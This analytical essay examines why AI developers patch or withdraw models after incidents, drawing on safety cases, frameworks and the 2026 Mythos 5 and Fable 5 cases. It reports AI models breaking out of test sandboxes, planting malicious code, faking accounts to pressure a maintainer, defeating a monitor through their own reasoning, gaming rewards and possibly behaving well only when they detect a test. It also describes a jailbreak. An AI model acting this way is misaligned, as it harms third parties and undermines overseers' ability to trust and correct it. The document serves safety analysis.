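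A company that withdraws a model loses income during the outage and may permanently lose customers to a rival. O'Brien and colleagues worried that careful firms would bear these costs while less careful ones benefited. They suggested that developers might pool the risk, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, so that a company forced to withdraw a model could recover part of its loss.

Companies seldom publish how they weigh safety against a product's appeal, but Anthropic has described one such discussion about Claude Mythos 5, a model it gives to selected partners without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company trained two versions. One had extra training exercises in respecting limits, such as accepting failure when a task was impossible. Anthropic chose the other, which did slightly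 worse on tests of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend) but which employees found much more usable.

Anthropic now believes that removing the exercises was a mistake. At the time, the difference in test results was within the normal variation between training runs, and the company had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. The decision came before release, so it was not a response to an incident, but it shows that a developer can choose the more attractive product without becoming more confident in its safety.

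Having an earlier version to restore explains much of the difference between the GPT-4o and Tay cases, since Microsoft had no older Tay. But an older model is not always an adequate substitute. O'Brien and colleagues note that if it accepts only shorter inputs, some customers' applications will stop working. The older model may also share the fault. In one of their invented scenarios, a model secretly hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power. The company shuts it down and refuses to restore any earlier model until it has checked whether that model could do the same.

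Microsoft could shorten Bing's conversations and Google could stop Gemini from generating pictures of people, so neither had to withdraw the whole product. O'Brien and colleagues recommended a low threshold for mild measures such as output filters and a high one for shutdown. A developer that follows this advice will withdraw systems less often, even if it is no more confident in them. It may have become more confident only in its ability to limit the harm.

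Milder harms are the least convincing explanation for why companies now keep systems running, because Grok's sexualized pictures of real people did more harm than Galactica's invented citations. But if milder harms were the reason, companies would still halt work on a system over more serious problems, and OpenAI did so in 2026. It paused training when its agents probed government websites, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model was deceptive.

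A company may also choose its response to protect its reputation. Popchanovska and colleagues draw on a theory of crisis communication in which an organization's response depends on how much responsibility the public assigns to it. The organization may deny the problem or blame someone else, make excuses, or apologize and offer compensation. X first responded to the Grok pictures by blaming the people who had written the prompts, which is little evidence of whether X thought it could fix the tool. Popchanovska and colleagues also warn that a reported response may be only a promise, so a company that announces a patch may not have made one.

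### The case for a real gain in confidence

Developers have better ways to correct a model than they had in 2016, and good reason to be more confident about some faults. Reuters found in tests that three of xAI's competitors could reliably refuse the requests that Grok fulfilled. OpenAI recognized GPT-4o's flattery within days and had a tested older version ready.

Developers can also correct a model while they are still training it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a case from February, when the company was training Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to get a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the exercises and resumed from a point before the model had learned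 these habits.

When C is low, even small improvements of this kind can change a developer's decision. With C at 10, raising p from 90% to 97% crosses the 95% threshold, so the developer patches the system instead of withdrawing it. Faster patching also lowers the threshold, to 91% if H falls from 5 to 1. With C at 85, a developer would keep the system running even with p at 90%, so its decision does not show whether its methods have improved.

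Greater confidence should therefore be easiest to detect where a company loses little by stopping, as with a demo, a limited release or an unreleased model. Developers have continued to stop in these cases, as Google did with Gemma and OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions suggest that developers still have substantial doubts and act on them when they have little to lose. The evidence is one-sided, however, because the public rarely hears about demos and unreleased models that a company patched without stopping.

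### Patches and claims in safety cases

A developer may be right that its patch will work and still be wrong about the AI system's overall behavior. The p in the decision model refers to a single fault, but a safety case usually rests on broader claims about how a system behaves. An incident can be a defeater for such a claim, meaning a reason to doubt it.

Under the method Barrett and colleagues apply, a claim and every claim that rests on it count as unsupported while a defeater against the first is unresolved, up to the conclusion that the system is safe. The developer can resolve the defeater by showing that it is mistaken. If it is correct, they have to change the argument or the system. A patch changes the system, so it can resolve a defeater about one behavior, but the developer may then wrongly treat the broader claim as fully restored.

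#### Anthropic's change of mind

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

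Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. If so, the remedy was to secure the tests. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, moved its own high-risk tests to stronger isolation, and built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt and ends the run. But by the end of August, Anthropic acknowledged that containment does not address why a model took dangerous actions.

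Anthropic's researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did. It stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof. In September Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also said that it should not have used what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

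Another incident supports the revised reading. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, so a configuration error did not cause the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

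If Anthropic had stopped at its July explanation, it could have repaired the test environments well and still been wrong about how Mythos 5 behaves.

#### Known faults and unknown ones

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It makes two separate claims about undetected misalignment: that a severe form affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from forms that appear only in particular situations is low.

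A successful patch supports the claim about known misalignment, because it fixes a fault the developer has found. It gives little support to the claims about unknown faults. The incident that led to the patch may even count against them, because it shows the developer's tests missed something serious. Anthropic says its checks before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in Mythos 5.

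Another invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a developer is 80% sure its tests are good. Good tests would let an incident like this through 5% of the time, and poor tests 50% of the time. After the incident, the developer should be only about 29% sure its tests are good. Patching the fault does not raise that figure, because the patch changes the model but not the tests.

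Barrett and colleagues leave open whether resolving a defeater should restore the original confidence in a safety case or increase it. The example suggests that confidence can also end up lower than before the incident, even after a perfect patch.

A developer can instead narrow its claim. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, quotes a very broad conclusion from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Three days after publishing the document, Anthropic clarified that some other passages covered only risks from failures similar to those it had already identified in the model, "not all future alignment risks".

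In September, Anthropic believed that current training methods could probably deal with the specific failures it had found, but it called robustly aligning extremely powerful future models an unsolved problem.

### What would justify keeping the broader claim

After an incident, a developer that wants to keep a broad claim about a model's behavior needs evidence about faults it has not yet found. It can start by looking for other cases that its tests missed. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is good evidence that the company had not overlooked many break-ins of this kind, but much weaker evidence about faults that don't involve the internet.

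The developer also needs new tests that the model would probably fail if the claim were false. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that researchers should treat a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests. If a model passes 99.9% of a benchmark, the 0.1% it fails are more informative, because the claim has to rule out those cases. A test that engineers used to develop the patch is a poor choice, since the patch may work only on that test.

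In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the original model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is a clear improvement, but 30% is still far too high to support a broad claim that a model respects limits, even in a test designed to provoke the behavior.

Some of the improvement may also appear only in tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed that they were being evaluated. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, good results reveal little about how it will act in real use. *nostalgebraist's shortform* raised a similar problem about the safety document for an earlier Claude model, asking whether a deceptive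 model would have produced the same observations. As with patches, a result that is almost as likely from a bad model as from a good one should barely change anyone's mind. A developer therefore needs tests that the model can't tell from real work, or evidence from real use.

The record of earlier models in real use can support confidence in a new one, but less so when the new model is much more capable. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that, for this reason, Anthropic gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview than for previous models.

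If the claim relies on several safeguards, the developer has to show that they won't all fail for the same reason. In the PyPI incident, a fault in Mythos 5 also disabled one of the Anthropic monitors meant to guard against it. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

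A developer should also say in advance what would make it give up the claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. It recommends that the company state in the safety case what observed behavior would invalidate it, partly because the company was working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the argument relied on. The reviewers could not tell whether Google had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model, so even a published argument may not reveal why a company was willing to run a system.

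Outsiders should judge whether the evidence is good enough, because a developer assessing its own model has a motive to find it safe. Barrett and colleagues recommend explicitly assigning critics to find flaws, and cite a missile defense system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. Anthropic has given METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, access to its transcripts and staff to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

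Sometimes the evidence a safety case needs doesn't exist. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through the defeaters in a safety case and withdraws the step about the equivalence of oversight for lack of evidence. Another defeater is that continued use of AI agents may change employees' behavior in unforeseeable ways, which no further evidence or better argument can resolve. A developer in this position may still have good reason to keep its system running if its safeguards work even when the model misbehaves, but it should withdraw its claim to know how the model will behave.

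## A government-ordered suspension: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and disabled it three days later because the US government had restricted who could use it. Anthropic wanted to keep the model running, so this is a rare case of a flagship product going offline against its developer's judgment.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on the same day and share one underlying model, which is better than almost any human expert at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations use the model for cyber defense. Fable 5, the version for everyone else, had heavy safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch.

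### How the models went offline

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a jailbreak that let them prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

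Accounts of June 12 conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that in a 1 p.m. Eastern call, the company was given 90 minutes to take down both models but no details of the threat. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or take the model down, and that Amodei declined. In all three accounts, Anthropic left Fable 5 running after the government had asked it to act.

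The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without government approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that when Amodei realized the models would have to go offline, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

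Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the directive the first known use of US export controls on an AI model. Fable 5 is a closed model, so the withdrawal took effect within hours and, unlike Meta's removal of the Galactica demo, left no official copies for the public to download.

### Anthropic's case against a recall

Anthropic responded the same evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, arguing that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

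Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow because it essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws. A universal jailbreak, by contrast, unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. The company, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards and had found lesser jailbreaks but no universal one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's documentation for the model in reporting that AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

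Anthropic also argued that other models could do the same thing. In later tests, three less capable models (its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could demonstrate the same exploit. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Other specialists pointed out in an open letter to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same weakness.

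These comparisons are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report added little danger, but they don't show how much more someone could have done with the technique. The exploit code also doesn't quite fit Anthropic's description of the results as routine defensive work, because Anthropic's later, more detailed account of its safeguards put exploit development in a high-risk category that Fable 5 is supposed to block.

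Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new models. That would be true if any narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, since every leading model has some. But the government was not proposing to treat every model alike.

### The government's concern

Sacks's argument rested on the danger of the model behind the safeguards. He said Amazon had found a way through the barrier between a consumer product and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and he thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the same bypass matters more in Fable 5 than in GPT-5.5, because anyone who manages to extend it reaches a more dangerous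 model. The premise that the model was dangerous came from Anthropic, which had repeatedly described the skills of Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release.

Officials may have had other information too. The news site Semafor reported that the White House suspected a group linked to China was involved, though later summaries of its reporting differ. Fortune (2026) says the White House suspected the group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, while Tom's Hardware says it suspected the group had gained access to Mythos and might copy the model's abilities. Anthropic replied that it blocks use of its products from inside China, and that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

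Trust between the administration and Anthropic was already poor. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, the jailbreak was partly an opportunity to impose controls that some officials already wanted. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models, but Sacks denied that this dispute had influenced the order.

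A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. The person also called the company "overly confident".

The government says it ran its own tests, but without the results, outsiders can't tell whether officials had seen more than Amazon's report. CNAS still described the severity of the jailbreak as contested two weeks after the order. Anthropic had better public evidence than the government about what the technique had produced. The government had a reasonable argument about the stakes, but gave little public evidence that this technique could unlock the abilities it feared.

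In the decision model from the previous section, the two sides disagreed mainly about H, the harm before a repair, and L, the further loss if the repair fails. Anthropic thought both were small, so it would have kept Fable 5 running even without much faith in a quick patch. Its unwillingness to withdraw the model is therefore only weak evidence that it trusted its ability to make repairs. The withdrawal is no evidence that Anthropic doubted that ability, because the company was obeying an order.

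### Customers during the suspension

Most customers could switch to another model, since Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 and its other models available. They had also had only three days to build anything on Fable 5, so the order broke far fewer applications than it would have a year later. "Hundreds of millions" presumably refers to the people who could have used the model, and far fewer can have come to depend on it.

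The suspension threatened Anthropic more than it threatened most of its customers. Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to go public, while its rivals' products stayed on the market. Herrera and Nolan called the controls an existential threat to the company.

Access returned in stages, starting on June 26, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1, after an outage of more than 18 days. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer, as did the other Mythos 5 partners, including those abroad. Subscribers on several plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7, after which they needed usage credits.

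### The repair

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington within two days of the order, but by June 16 the talks were deadlocked. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. A US official told Axios that Anthropic thought it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning further changes. The NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found those changes inadequate, and Anthropic had to improve them.

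Microsoft set its own condition for Tay's return, as Google did for Gemini's pictures of people. In this case, outsiders tested the fix and rejected the first attempt. One possible benefit of a withdrawal, then, is that it gives an outside body leverage over the quality of the fix. But the agencies did not publish the standard the final version had to meet.

The main repair was a new classifier, trained to recognize and block the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, which the engineers already knew about.

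When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. But Anthropic's own tests had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, so a user may still get much the same result unless that model's safeguards prevent it. Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 makes sense as a response to the government's fear about what else Fable 5 could do once someone gets past its defenses, but it does little to prevent the results that Amazon obtained.

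#### What the classifier costs

The classifiers have to separate attackers from defenders who ask similar questions. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid;
- high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits or finding flaws that other widely available models would miss;
- low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find;
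- benign uses, such as debugging or fixing a known flaw.

Anthropic aims to block the first two categories and allow benign uses. It allows many low-risk requests but deliberately blocks a large share of such requests as a "safety margin", so that an attacker who slightly deceives the classifier still gets only something fairly harmless. Anthropic had already made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users had complained. It believes that all the jailbreaks reported by June 30 unlocked only requests within this margin.

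The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, but a hypothetical example shows why the number matters. Suppose that 100 of every million coding requests come from attackers, and that a stricter classifier catches 99 of them instead of 90 but blocks 2% of harmless requests instead of 1%. It stops nine more attacks and blocks about 10,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 1,100 for each extra attack stopped. That may be worthwhile if each attack could disable a hospital, but not if the attackers could simply use another model.

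#### Where the repair acts

The new classifier, like any other, operates outside the model and leaves the model's ability in place. Anthropic had a commercial reason not to train that ability away, because Mythos 5 runs on the same model and its partners want the ability for defensive work. Anthropic could also have built the classifier while Fable 5 stayed online, and with any of its other models this would probably have been a routine patch.

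Anthropic also wrote that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. It expected people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. It planned to make serious jailbreaks hard to develop, find them before criminals do, and detect and shut down attacks that get through. To help detect and stop those attacks, it had begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which it said had real drawbacks for its relationships with customers.

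Anthropic was therefore confident that it could limit the harm from jailbreaks, but did not claim that it could remove the weakness. The government accepted this partial repair when it lifted the controls, although it had reportedly demanded unbreakable safeguards. Anthropic adds that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgment, reported secondhand by the company, is hard to reconcile with taking the model offline, unless officials thought that even a small weakness in the safeguards was unacceptable for a model this capable.

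The repair concerned people who misuse a model. It did nothing to correct the recklessness that Anthropic later found in Mythos 5 itself.

### Scoring the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no common way to rate how bad the jailbreak was. By June 18 they were reportedly discussing a framework for judging future ones, and on June 30 Anthropic proposed a scale it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) notes that the proposal focuses on a jailbreak's impact rather than just whether one is possible.

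Mitchell (2026) reported on July 3, in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, that a fuller draft had followed within days of the models' return. The draft rates jailbreaks by Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). CNAS had proposed its own scale a week earlier, and both use four criteria.

| What the criterion measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's scale |
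|---|---|---|
| How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of task it works on | Breadth of capability gain | Universality |
| How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate criterion |
| How easily others can get hold of the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Whether it works in one exchange, a long conversation or an extended agent task | No separate criterion | Depth |

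Under Anthropic's draft, an assessor scores the jailbreak on each of four criteria and adds the scores to get a provisional level. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the scores are roughly logarithmic too, adding them is like multiplying the underlying quantities, so a jailbreak that is both powerful and easy to find rates much higher than one that is only powerful. If the score for capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however widely known or easy to use it is.

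Under the draft, the assessor may then raise the level but never lower it. One reason to raise it is that the developer cannot quickly mitigate the jailbreak, for example because it exploits a basic ability that would take a long time to patch.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same behavior today rates CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

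Measuring against existing tools is a sensible way to judge how much one jailbreak helps an attacker, and it also builds Anthropic's main argument from June into the scale. If other models could do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak would rate CJS-0. An official who believed the technique gave access to Mythos-level abilities would score it much higher. Using the scale, Anthropic and the official could have seen exactly where they disagreed, but they would still have needed tests to settle it. The baseline also rises whenever a company releases a more capable model, so an ability rated dangerous this year may add nothing to the score next year if several companies sell it by then.

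The two proposals differ more over how to respond after scoring a jailbreak. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a banking system, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately, but not to suspend the model. CNAS recommends that the government match its response to the risk, from a patch, through wider repairs to the safeguards and identity checks, to cutting off public access.

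In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks, modeled on CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the system rates them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of Anthropic's four criteria.

### Jailbreaks after the return

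There appear to have been no public reports of a serious jailbreak of the restored Fable 5 by early December 2026. The best independent evidence comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which the safety research organization FAR.AI published at the end of July. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

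FAR.AI's result supports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards are strong compared with other companies'. It doesn't show whether the June repair worked, because Fable 5's original safeguards might also have held. The result also makes the government's choice of target look odd if the aim was to stop the easiest jailbreaks, but not if it was to protect the most dangerous model.

A lack of public reports could also mean that few people are looking, or that they have not published what they found. Anthropic opened a channel for outside researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls it much more transparent than usual, because anyone can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement and can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But the program pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks,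 so a researcher who finds a way to get Fable 5 to help with biological weapons has to report it elsewhere.

Tests of newer models from other companies fit Anthropic's view that nobody can yet prevent every jailbreak. In November, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimated that a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking the chemical-weapons safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

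Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to business customers whose data it does not retain. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that a tool Anthropic opened for public testing in November looks for misuse spread across many requests, while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. A jailbreak like Amazon's is a natural target for such monitoring, because one request to find flaws in code looks much like any other.

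## What developers and the law say about when to withdraw

Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling Fable 5, but it was then defending one product against one order. Developers have also written about correction and withdrawal more generally, in statements of principle and in safety frameworks, which set out how a company will manage severe risks. These texts are better evidence of what developers expect from their own repairs, but a statement of principle is easy to publish, and a framework commits a company only to what is written in it.

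### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a system, watches how people use it, corrects what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next system. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published by March 2025, explains the reasoning. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, developers should treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant, which is why OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning from each how to make the next one safe, and on this view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

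OpenAI had some experience to support this. About two years after opening its API in June 2020, it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, and that existing tests had limitations. Peter Lee had said something similar after Tay, but he was explaining a withdrawal, whereas OpenAI made correction after release a normal part of its plan. When OpenAI keeps ChatGPT running after a failure, it is therefore following a policy it adopted in advance, and the decision is weak evidence of how much it trusts that particular fix.

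The case for iterative deployment assumes that real use reveals faults that tests miss, and that the developer will notice and correct those faults before they do unacceptable harm. OpenAI's texts offer plenty of support for the first assumption but much less for the second. Grok's image edits show that the first can hold when the second fails, since the abuse was visible within days and continued after several fixes.

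OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for this treatment. It might test them in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools that the models have developed rather than the models themselves. These measures all limit a release, but the post gives no rule for withdrawing a model that the public already has.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post misplaces the burden of proof because it favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A safety case instead requires the developer to show that the system is safe. OpenAI later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model missed the company's own standards, which counts against Brundage's reading, at least as a prediction.

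MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* disputes OpenAI's claim to be "embracing uncertainty". MIRI argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction, uncertainty is a reason to wait until developers know how to build it safely. This argument is hard to rebut for a failure nobody could reverse, but it has little bearing on a chatbot that flatters people. How well iterative deployment works therefore depends on how well developers can tell beforehand which failures could be reversed.

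#### A withdrawal that ended with a test

In 2026 OpenAI withdrew a model from its own employees and later restored their access. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and a limited number of staff had been using it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed, including cases where the model got around restrictions on its access.

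OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. It added a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something nobody would approve. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

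OpenAI named a test and reported a result, which is more than Microsoft did when it set its condition for Tay's return. But OpenAI gave no figures and no pass mark, and it judged the severity of the remaining failures itself. It also replayed only failures its engineers already knew about. The pause hurt OpenAI far less than taking down ChatGPT would have.

OpenAI concluded that testing before release must be combined with monitoring and "the ability to pause or roll back when needed". This explicitly makes reversal part of its approach, without specifying when it is needed.

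### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the requirements of California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In it, OpenAI promises to monitor models after release, investigate incidents and address their root causes. For models under the EU's AI Act, the company will also reassess the risks and update its published report "as appropriate" if a serious incident or another change materially undermines its reasons for accepting those risks.

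OpenAI's framework does not mention withdrawing, recalling or rolling back a model, so it does not specify what would trigger a withdrawal, who would order it or when the model could return. The rule before release is firmer, since OpenAI will not deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risks until it has added enough safeguards. The nearest thing to a trigger after release is OpenAI's promise to record foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risks might no longer hold, but it does not promise to take the model down if one of them occurs.

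Even a firm rule on withdrawal would probably not have applied to most of the famous incidents. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk centers on severe harm, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Other companies' policies have a similar focus. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, in nine of them. A chatbot that flatters its users or invents citations need not cross any such threshold, so the company can decide for itself whether to withdraw it.

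OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 is clearer about who decides. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said that the committee can delay a release until the company has resolved its concerns. The leaders who make the initial decision are also responsible for the company's revenue, the incentive problem that Goemans and colleagues listed as a defeater.

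OpenAI was rewriting this framework by August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. That overhead is better evidence of what OpenAI believes than most of what it has written, because a company would be unlikely to use so much computing power to watch models it fully trusted.

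Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have a more specific rule. The second version, from October 2024, required the company to act promptly if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had. The chief executive and a designated safety officer could approve interim measures, such as blocking some answers or handing one subject to a less capable model. If these were not enough, Anthropic would "de-deploy" the model, replace it with one below the danger threshold, and restore the original once the company could meet the required standard. Developers can rewrite voluntary rules like this one around the time the rules become burdensome. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that loosened its earlier promise to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards.

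The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provide for updating a released model's safety case and safeguards as new evidence comes in, which is a procedure for fixing a model in place.

All three companies have also signed the EU's code of practice. Its safety chapter commits them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its systemic risks are not acceptable, and to assess the risks again before going ahead. OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as a public summary of how it follows the code, but the framework omits this commitment.

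The wording matters more as governments give it legal force. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed what 12 companies' frameworks commit them to, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It did so partly because new laws use the frameworks to hold companies to account. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A promise in a framework to withdraw a model would therefore be more binding than a blog post. But companies also have a reason to promise only what they are sure to do, so a framework that doesn't mention withdrawal is weak evidence that the company would never withdraw a model.

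#### OpenAI's plan of November 2026

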